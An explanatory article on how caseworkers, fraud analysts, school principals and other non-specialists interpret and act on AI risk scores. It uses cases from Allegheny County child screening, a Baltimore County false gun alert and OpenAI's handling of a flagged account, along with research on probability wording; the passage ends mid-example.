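# Can non-specialist staff act on AI risk scores? Explanation, consistency and human review

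## What is a risk score, and who has to act on it?

A risk score is a number or band that a statistical model produces to estimate or rank how likely a specified outcome is in a given case. The outcome might be that a card payment is fraudulent, or that a court removes a child from home within two years. Organisations use risk scores when cases arrive faster than staff can study them, and many leave at least part of the decision to a person, such as a caseworker, police officer, fraud analyst or border agent. The frontline worker is the person who receives the model's output and decides what happens to the case. A system has a "human in the loop" if nothing can happen until that person decides or approves.

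Most frontline workers are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in statistics or machine learning. They may know the work itself extremely well or hardly at all, and the difference matters.

### From a payment to a person

A fraud queue that a large online merchant ran in 2019 shows how data becomes a score that a worker acts on. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that used this queue to test whether explanations help analysts. The scores come from a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Such a model learns from past payments whose outcome the merchant already knows. It then takes a set of facts about each new payment and gives the payment a score between 0 and 1000.

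Two cut-offs then sort the payments. The system approves those scoring under 500 without human involvement (82.1% of payments) and declines those scoring above 617 (another 3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between, along with some from outside that range that the merchant's own rules of thumb pick out. Each of these ranges is a band, meaning a set of scores that the organisation treats alike. An alert is a notice to staff that a score or detection has passed a set threshold, and here a payment's arrival in the review queue serves as the alert. The merchant chooses the cut-offs based on what each kind of mistake costs it.

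The analyst sees the score alongside the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision but takes far more time. The merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor if the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, and may lose an honest customer if the analyst declines a legitimate one.

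The software handles most of the easy cases, so people review the payments for which the model's score is least decisive. Even so, only about 15% of the payments under review were fraudulent. An analyst who approved all of them would have been right about 85% of the time without stopping any fraud.

### Why 18 out of 20 is not a 90% chance

A risk score may be a probability, which estimates how often the outcome happens in cases like this one, or a percentile rank, which shows where the case ranks among other cases. The two can look identical on a screen.

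Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a ranked score since August 2016, when it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener helps decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the screener enters the details of the call, then clicks to generate the score from records the county already holds. The tool scores every child on the report, but the screener sees only the highest score.

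The meaning of that 16 depends on how the designers built the scale. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the method for the second version. The model weights 126 facts, including the child's age, earlier reports and a parent's time in the county jail, to estimate the probability that the child will enter court-ordered care within two years. The designers then converted the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of referred children. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for estimated risk, while one who scores 18 ranks above about 85% of referred children and below the top 10%.

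A score of 18 out of 20 is a rank, not a 90% chance of any outcome. In the test data, only around 55% of referrals with a child who scored 20 led to a placement, and the rate for an 18 would presumably be lower. Those figures come only from reports that the county had investigated, since the designers left the others out when they built the model. A rank may be enough for choosing which of today's reports to open first, but it is a poor guide to whether a visit is warranted, because the riskiest 5% of a very safe group may still be quite safe.

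Scores in the highest and lowest bands can appear to the screener as labels instead of numbers. Under the 2019 rules, if the top score was above 17 and the report included a child of 16 or younger, the screener saw "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the number, and the default was to investigate. A supervisor could override that default (an override is any decision that departs from what the score or its default recommends) but had to justify it in writing. If the top score was under 11 and every child was at least 12, the screener saw a low-risk label and a recommendation not to investigate. By 2024, the low-risk label covered scores up to 12 and children as young as seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The label depends on policy as well as prediction, so for a report with a top score of 12 and a single eight-year-old, the screener would have seen a number under the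 earlier rule and "low risk" under the later one.

The high-risk definition also covers more families than the scale suggests. Scores of 18 to 20 account for 15% of referred children, but 24% of referrals met the definition in 2019. The likely reason is the rule about showing the highest score, which means one high-scoring child is enough to flag everyone on the report.

### How many alerts are correct?

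A risk score expressed as a probability is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. If a well-calibrated model's estimates are all below 50%, doubling them keeps the cases in the same order but makes every probability wrong. Calibration can also differ between groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues found a slight difference by race in how often high-risk flags proved correct, which they took to suggest that non-black children's scores were somewhat too high relative to black children's.

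Four other quantities matter for alerts. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that set off an alert, and specificity is the share of the remaining cases that don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Vendors often quote sensitivity, but a worker responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value, and the two can differ greatly.

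Suppose a system with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 cases, of which 2% are true. It correctly flags 160 (80%) of the 200 true cases and wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the other 9,800.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 25% of the alerts (160 of 650) are correct, even though the system catches four in five true cases. Cases without the outcome are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. If the base rate rises to 15%, as in the merchant's review queue, and the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it produces 1,200 correct alerts and 425 false ones, so almost three quarters of its alerts are correct. A worker who moves from one setting to the other with the same software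 would need to treat the same alert quite differently.

In Allegheny, fewer than half of the referrals flagged as high-risk led to a placement. Vaithianathan and colleagues give this share (the flag's positive predictive value) as 47.6% in a table and around 43% in their text. The table also shows that the flag caught 53.7% of the referrals that led to a placement. Together with the share of referrals flagged, these figures imply that about 21% of all investigated referrals led to a placement. A family flagged as high-risk was therefore more than twice as likely as the average investigated family to have a child removed.

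The other half of those flags were not necessarily errors. An investigation may have brought help that made removal unnecessary, or a child may have suffered harm that fell short of what a judge requires to order removal. The model predicts placement because placement is on record, but the screener has to decide whether somebody should visit.

### Two kinds of non-specialist

Allegheny call screeners are domain experts, but they do not know how the model works. They spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical referral and hear details of the allegation that are not in a database. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022 found that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the tool weighted them, despite their training. Some reran the tool with slightly altered details to see how the score would change.

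An earlier evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), was more positive. Most screeners understood how the score worked, and all those surveyed said they were adequately prepared to use it. The two findings are compatible, because a person can know that the score ranks children on a scale of 20 using county records, and feel ready to use it, without knowing why a particular family scored 19.

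A school principal who receives a weapons alert is in a weaker position, because the principal doesn't know the model or much about assessing armed threats. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in a central office validate or cancel each alert, and principals get notices only "for awareness purposes". On 20 October 2025, the system sent an alert about a student at Kenwood High School at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew guns on the student, who had been holding a bag of chips.

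According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video, and not noticed the cancellation until afterwards. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could easily hide the cancellation. The district said it had trained principals in person, but the investigators could not confirm this because it produced no attendance logs. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, roughly as expected when the base rate is tiny. A company spokesperson blamed this alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of the student's hand.

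Knowing more about how the software works would probably not have helped the principal much. The principal lacked more basic information, namely that such alerts are nearly always false, that someone else was responsible for checking them, and that someone had already done so. The screener lacks a different kind of knowledge, which a lesson on base rates would not provide.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, gives the standard division into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Kenwood resembles an error of commission, although the principal overlooked the contrary information rather than knowingly setting it aside. Domain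 experts can show the bias too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong advice. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, where people reject useful advice because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm do better overall. Staff whose alerts are wrong three times in four will have many reasons to lose confidence in them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the United States Military Academy with the general public, concluded that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion,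 or the reverse.

### What the worker has to do

The person who acts on the score has to decide correctly and consistently, and give reasons. Deciding correctly means telling the 160 from the 490, usually by using information the model did not have, such as what the caller said or what the cardholder said when phoned.

Consistency is the extent to which different workers, or one worker at different times, make the same decision on the same case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services made consistency an explicit aim of the tool because screeners had been disagreeing with one another. Before 2016, they had sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and declined to investigate one in four of the highest-risk ones, although these risk levels come from the model's own ranking.

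The county's 2019 rules required written reasons only from a supervisor who overrode the high-risk default. A parent facing an investigation might well want reasons when staff follow the score, too. In the worked example, a team that acted on all 650 alerts would be perfectly consistent, but it would be wrong 490 times and could give no reason beyond the alert itself.

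## What turns a detected signal into a decision someone can act on?

Someone has to decide five things before anyone can act on an alert. In the merchant's fraud queue, for example, the merchant had decided most of them before the analyst started work.

1. What the system detected. A payment looked enough like past frauds to score, say, 560.
2. What the detection means in this case. The buyer's internet connection is in another country, which could point to a thief or to a cardholder on holiday.
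3. Which question the worker has to answer. The analyst decides whether the sale should go through, which is narrower than whether the buyer is a criminal.
4. Which actions are open. The analyst can approve, decline or escalate.
5. Who may take each action, and who may cancel it. The analyst can approve or decline alone, but contacting the customer falls to a senior colleague.

The software only detects a signal, and the worker has to interpret it. The organisation has to decide beforehand what question the worker must answer, what the options are and who has the authority to act, because someone looking at a possible gunman on a phone screen has no time to work these out.

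Police often go straight from a detected signal to acting on it. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers writing in Salon, argue that once a system signals a threat, people stop asking how certain the prediction is and ask only what to do about it. They cite Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police arrested at gunpoint after facial recognition software wrongly connected her to frauds in North Dakota. She spent five months in jail, though she had never visited the state. The software had detected a resemblance between faces, which did not establish that Lipps had committed fraud. Her whereabouts at the time were far more direct evidence. Research at Lungu and Johnson's university with police chiefs found that some forces have strict policies on when technology may replace an officer's judgement, while others have none.

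### How likely is likely enough?

An action threshold is the value of p, the probability that an alert is correct, above which a given action is worth taking. It follows from C_FP, the cost of acting needlessly (a "false positive"), and C_FN, the cost of failing to act when the danger is real (a "false negative").

If the worker acts, there is a chance of 1 − p that the action is needless, so the expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the worker does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

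(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the worker should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in American civil courts. Criminal courts require much stronger proof because they treat a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal.

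Suppose an alert has a 25% chance of being correct, about the positive predictive value in the earlier worked example. If the worker can respond by phoning someone, assume that missing a true case would do nine times as much harm as a needless call. If the response is to send armed police, assume that sending them needlessly would do four times as much harm as failing to send them when needed. The two columns below use different units of harm, so figures can be compared only within a column.

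| | Phone call | Armed response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting needlessly | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of failing to act | 9 | 1 |
| Action threshold | 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |
| Expected cost of acting at 25% | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| Expected cost of not acting at 25% | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

The alert justifies the call but is far from justifying the armed response. An instruction to "respond to alerts above 20%" would therefore be useless unless it defined "respond".

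It can be reasonable to rate a needless armed response as worse than failing to send police to a real gunman, because C_FN measures only the harm of leaving out one particular action, given everything else that people will do. If staff can check the camera within a minute, holding armed officers back for that minute usually does little harm. If nobody is going to check, holding them back could lead to deaths. If that harm is rated 99 times as bad as a needless response, the threshold drops to 1%, far below a 25% alert. Most of the disagreement over when to send police is about the size of these harms and whether a less disruptive check is available.

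Checking an alert by phone also changes the probability that it is correct. If 250 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and a call confirms the danger in 90% of the true cases and mistakenly in 4% of the false ones, the calls confirm 225 true alerts and 30 false ones. A confirmed alert then has an 88% chance of being correct, which is above the 80% required for an armed response. An unconfirmed alert has about a 3% chance, which is too low to justify even another call.

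Developers still have to decide where to set the alert threshold. Lungu and Johnson describe it as a control knob that, when lowered, catches more threats but produces more false alarms. Developers can plot this trade-off at every setting, usually as a receiver operating characteristic curve, but they still have to judge how many false alarms to accept for each gun detected. Designers of tests for infectious disease often accept extra false positives because a clinician will examine the patient afterwards. Omnilert, the company behind Baltimore County's gun detector, gave a similar justification in a statement to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Its system sends every possible firearm to trained reviewers, on the grounds that no error is worse than overlooking a real gun. That is a good reason to set a low threshold for review, but not for calling the police.

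### The model's question and the caseworker's question

The formula works only if p is the probability of the thing the worker has to decide about, and often it isn't. Allegheny's screeners, for instance, use a score that predicts placement in care to help them decide whether to investigate a call.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes another large county, in the western United States, where child protection staff also see a score from 1 to 20. The model uses the county's existing records on the family and the alleged perpetrator, but no facts from the account the caller has just given. The legal standard for screening, however, is whether conduct harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore warn that the model's predictions do not fully correspond to that standard.

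Suppose a teacher reports a fresh burn on a child whose family has no record with the county, while a neighbour reports shouting at a home with ten earlier referrals. The home with the long record would probably get the higher score, although the burn is the stronger reason to visit today. That home's score would be the same if the neighbour had reported a broken arm, because the score doesn't include the allegation. A worker who knows this can consider the caller's account alongside the score, but one who assumes the allegation is included may treat a low score as a reason to doubt it.

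"Acting" in that county also covers several decisions. A hotline supervisor sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to a duty caseworker or the police, and dismisses calls that contain no allegation. Most other reports go to a team of a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who decide whether to screen the report in and, if so, whether to open an investigation or a less intrusive assessment. An investigation intrudes more on a family that did nothing wrong, so it should require a higher probability than an assessment. Staff can't apply both thresholds using a single rank from 1 to 20 unless someone has worked out what each rank means for each decision.

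Even a perfect forecast of harm would leave open whether a visit would prevent it. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that the agency has to consider whether its involvement would reduce the harm, and which kind of involvement would do so. The derivation above assumed that acting on a true case averts the whole loss. If it averts only a share e of the loss, the threshold rises to

C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

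If the phone call has the same costs but averts only a third of the loss, the threshold for making it is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The alert that easily justified a call before now has a risk exactly equal to the threshold. By the same reasoning, a family at moderate risk whom a visit would help could be a better candidate for one than a very high-risk family for whom the agency has nothing useful to offer.

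It is also hard to agree on how much weight to give each error, because the errors affect different people. A missed case can end in a child's death, and brings the agency bad publicity and political pressure. A needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family, mostly out of public view. Haim and Vaithianathan say that agencies could therefore be expected to over-investigate. If an agency gives full weight to its own embarrassment in the formula but less to the family's distress, its threshold will be too low even if the arithmetic is correct.

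Another drawback of predicting removal is that agencies and courts decide it themselves. A model trained on past removals learns partly which children were in danger and partly which families officials chose to separate. The score is still relevant to the present allegation because a family's history is evidence about future risk, and Haim and Vaithianathan accept that deciding to intervene regularly involves some prediction of how parents will behave. But the score can inform only part of the judgement, and the screener needs to know which part.

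### An alert that staff cancelled in Baltimore County

Several people handled the false gun alert at Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025, most of them as the system's designers intended. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesperson said the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the team verified it and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.

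Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to findings by the Maryland Inspector General for Education reported in The Baltimore Banner. Two of the district's safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the police department reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it arrived. Omnilert's reviewers had reached the opposite result, but they were judging whether the object could be a gun, while the district's reviewers had to judge whether there was a threat that needed the police.

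Under the district's procedure, only a validated alert was supposed to reach the police as a call for help, so the cancellation should have ended the matter. But the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert at 7:17, which set off a separate call to the precinct. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, the first officer arrived six minutes later in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police handcuffed and searched the student.

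The district's timeline notes that nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system after the alert was cancelled. The armed response was arranged person to person, outside the software, where the cancellation had no effect. The uncertainty about the object may also have been lost as people passed the message on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, states that the principal's message described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon. If that second-hand account is right, a report of a doubtful object became a report of a person with a weapon in about six minutes, with no new evidence.

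The district seemed unsure who had authority to act. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. Three days after the incident, she clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent said that humans have to verify a threat before officers report to the location. A principal could easily get the procedure wrong on the night of an incident if the district's own spokesperson got it wrong on a calm weekday.

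The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which responds to objects and movement and does not consider a person's race or gender. The student's grandfather rejected that finding and asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white. The finding doesn't address that question because it covers only the software. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November.

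These changes are sensible but rely heavily on every recipient remembering the procedure. If the precinct had been required to check an alert's current status before sending anyone, it would have caught the mistake without the principal's help. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and according to Omnilert, everyone who received it was also notified that it had been cancelled.

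Four students sued over the incident on 17 November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* lists claims of unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of the student and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. At least six police cars came, and officers handcuffed all four teenagers. The students also allege that the officers on the scene had the picture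 but failed to look at it properly before drawing their guns.

Their lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal "still overrides the cancellation" and asked whether she had the authority to do so. The Inspector General's account describes an oversight, with the principal noticing the cancellation only later. If she knowingly overrode trained staff, the remedy would be clearer limits on authority, but if she missed the message, it would be a better display. Under either account, the district's procedure did not allow her to send police based on her own judgement of the image.

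The students also allege in their complaint that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, which a non-specialist could easily misread as a 90% chance of a gun, enough to clear even the 80% threshold in the worked example. But a confidence rating is a probability only if the system is calibrated, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required a call to law enforcement. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit presents this as a false-positive rate above 99%. That slightly overstates the finding, because an alert can be correct without requiring a call, as it might be if a camera spotted a gun in a police officer's holster. Still, at a 1% chance of a real threat, an immediate armed response is justified only if failing to send one when it is needed is at least 99 times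 as bad as sending one needlessly. By 7:17 three people had looked at the image and cancelled the alert, so the chance of a real threat was far lower than 1%.

### The account that OpenAI banned

At Kenwood, someone called the police about a harmless student. OpenAI faced the opposite outcome after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Police said an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

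OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities about interactions describing gun violence. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the activity fell short of "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

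OpenAI and the people suing it still disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), an NPR report, covers 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed that September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to be a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies that its global affairs chief took part in the original decision or that public relations played any role. The flag, the ban and the decision not to report are well supported, but the claim that executives overruled a recommendation remains an allegation.

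Banning a user and referring them to the police require different judgments. To close an account, staff need to know whether the user broke the company's rules, which the conversations alone may show. To contact the police, they need to judge whether a real person is in danger, which depends on facts that a chat log may not contain, such as whether the user has a gun. OpenAI's reported standard also requires the danger to be imminent. The shooting came eight months after the flag, so even a correct forecast of it might not have met that standard.

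Under the cost formula, the bar would be much lower. If missing a massacre is 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, then a referral is worthwhile at a probability of about one in 10,000. But a company following that rule could report thousands of harmless people for each one who goes on to attack somebody, and some of them would be writing fiction or in distress. OpenAI says its teams try to identify warning signs while protecting users' privacy. A call to the police also carries more risk than the phone call in the worked example, because the caller doesn't control what the police do next, as the students at Kenwood discovered. The benefit is uncertain too, since it depends on whether the police could have found enough to intervene eight months early.

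These considerations make a fixed threshold hard to defend if it is very high or very low. They also favour a step between a ban and a police referral, such as a review by outside threat-assessment specialists. A ban alone does little to reduce the danger to other people, and it can cut off the information staff need to judge that danger. The shooter opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the attack.

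## Why do people given the same output decide differently?

OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to call the police about one flagged account. People differ in caution and experience, so some disagreement is inevitable whatever the output contains. An incomplete output adds to the disagreement because each reader has to fill in what is missing.

| What the worker sees | One reader assumes | Another reader assumes |
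|---|---|---|
| "High risk", with no definition | Harm is more likely than not | The risk is well above average, which could mean 20% |
| A score of 11 out of 20 | The case is ordinary and can wait | The score is inconclusive, so the case needs a closer look |
| "30% risk", with no reference group | That is high, because most people are at 5% | That is low for the sort of case that reaches this desk |
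| A low score beside an alarming allegation | The score already includes the allegation | The score leaves the allegation out |
| An alert with no prescribed response | Phone the family today | Make a note and wait for a second alert |

Both readers in each row are being reasonable, and they would probably not discover that they disagree until they had handled the same case differently.

### What "very likely" means

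Much of the evidence on undefined words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines each of its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms that way. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each term,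 and a fourth saw a narrower range.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. Overall, 53% of these readers' best estimates fell outside the official ranges. Including numbers in the sentence cut that share to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. The separate table of definitions helped only slightly.

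Individual volunteers gave fairly stable values to the same word from one sentence to the next, so most of the variation was between people. Team members who interpret a word differently could work together for years without noticing. The event can be vague too. Volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level, and Budescu and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the first event was vaguer. Similarly, a caseworker who reads that a child is "likely to suffer harm" has to guess both how likely the harm is and how much harm is meant.

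The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Readers who saw the numerical range in the sentence matched the official meaning 40% of the time, against 27% for those who had a link to the definitions. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that the second group opened the link only about one time in eight. An organisation that defines "high risk" in a staff manual should probably expect similar results.

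Wintle and colleagues ran their own version with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and the reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to the definitions and a pop-up box helped much less. Anyone who copied the bracketed range would have scored 100%, so even readers who were shown the official range often kept some of their own meaning.

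An alternative is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Budescu describes ranges that researchers derived from how Americans use the words. These matched only around 40% of British and Australian readings, though that was better than the 26% matched by the official ranges.

### Labels against numbers in violence risk assessment

The climate and intelligence studies tested what people understood but did not require them to judge a person. Researchers on violence risk have asked people to make such judgements, and their results are less favourable to numbers.

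Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises a 2014 experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They read about a sexual offender who scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a widely used risk tool. Each read a label ("Low" or "High" risk), a comparison with the typical sex offender's rate of reoffending (three quarters of that rate or 2.91 times it), or the share of men with that score whom police rearrested for a sexual offence within five years (9.4% or 31.2%).

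Participants who read a label rated the high scorer as riskier than the low scorer, but those who read either kind of number did not. Some participants had just read that the low scorer's rate was three quarters of the typical rate, yet almost 80% of them said he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders. Across all the groups, 95% of participants thought the man would commit another sexual offence within five years.

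The labels made people respond to the score, but not accurately. Given a rearrest rate of 31.2%, most participants should have lowered their estimate of the high scorer's risk, but the word "High" led them to raise it. Rearrests miss some offences, but a great many would have to go undetected to justify near-certainty. Palo Alto University's summary warns that a label can also implicitly recommend a course of action to the court, rather than only describe the risk.

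Labels for middling risk also mislead people. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment with 155 former jurors, in which people told only that a defendant was "medium risk" severely overestimated his chance of reoffending. Predictions were lower when the report gave an actual rate.

*Improving Our Risk Communication* reports that professionals prefer verbal risk labels but agree little on what they mean or where one ends and the next begins. *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about how to interpret such labels. The clinicians' verbal ratings of one group of violent offenders also shifted depending on which other group they compared it with. Adding a verbal term to a numerical probability did not change their hypothetical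 decisions.

A risk label can differ greatly from its everyday meaning. FoVOx, a tool that estimates a psychiatric patient's chance of committing another violent offence within two years, starts its "high" band at 20%, so a "high risk" patient can have a four in five chance of not committing one. The medium band runs from 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference in risk. In *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*, about three quarters of the patients whom researchers scored fell into that band, so the label did little to distinguish most of them from one another.

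Showing staff both the label and the percentage may not lead them to the same decision. Clinicians in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* typically used the two together, and an occupational therapist said the percentage showed differences between patients that a step from "low" to "moderate" would hide. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a small study of a suicide risk tool, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to labels, but they also wanted clearer guidance on interpreting them and found it hard to say what level should cause concern. Two clinicians who agree that a patient's risk is 8% can still make different decisions if one would act at 5% and the other at 10%.

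People's other beliefs can also affect how they act on a clear output. In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 people who work on pretrial release read short descriptions of a person facing charges. Presenting the risk as a probability or a frequency, or as the chance of success or failure, made no difference to their recommendations. A high risk level made participants more likely to recommend release with conditions instead of unconditional release when the person was White, but not when the person was Black.

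### A percentage of which group?

Percentages can be ambiguous too, because they depend on the sample the tool's developers used to calculate them. The 31.2% for a Static-99R score of 6 comes from a sample of high-risk, high-needs offenders. In the routine sample, the same score corresponds to 14.7%. A court that acted on any risk above 20% would reach opposite conclusions about the same man, depending on which sample the expert used.

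Experts have some choice in how they report a risk score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators, who could compare a score with any of four samples and report it as a ratio, a rate or a percentile. The researchers saw signs that evaluators favoured the side that had hired them. Frontline workers rarely have a side in that sense, but whoever designs their screen also has to choose how to present the score. "30% risk" next to "average for cases in this queue: 15%" is much harder to misread than "30% risk" alone.

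### When the score conflicts with the reader's own view

Workers who have read a file usually have an opinion before they consider the score. In the suicide risk study, more than half of the clinicians thought the tool's score was too low for the higher-risk of two fictional patients. One clinician might lower their own estimate in response, while another might conclude that the tool had missed something.

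People who are more confident in their own answer seem less likely to switch to an AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, rated their confidence, and then saw an AI system's answer. When the answers conflicted, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident, and 25% if they were two points more confident.

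Participants reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing the AI's answers, although they had read that its past accuracy was about 76%. On average, they would have done better by accepting more of its answers. The analysis was exploratory and the participants were not handling real cases, so the direction of the link between confidence and keeping one's own answer matters more than the exact odds. When two colleagues see the same conflict between a score and a case file, the more confident one is more likely to keep their original view, whether or not they are the better judge.

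### Measuring disagreement

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. They divide it by source:

- Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements. One screener investigates half of all reports and a colleague investigates a third.
- Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two screeners investigate equally often, but one takes school reports more seriously and the other worries more about infants.
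- Occasion noise is one person's variation from one time to another, perhaps because of tiredness or the case they saw just before. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat it as the unstable part of pattern noise.

An agreed action threshold reduces level noise, while reducing pattern noise requires agreement on which facts matter. Neither would do much about inconsistency caused by screeners' tiredness at the end of a shift.

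The simplest way to detect noise is to give two workers the same cases without letting them confer. Suppose A and B each review 100 alerts:

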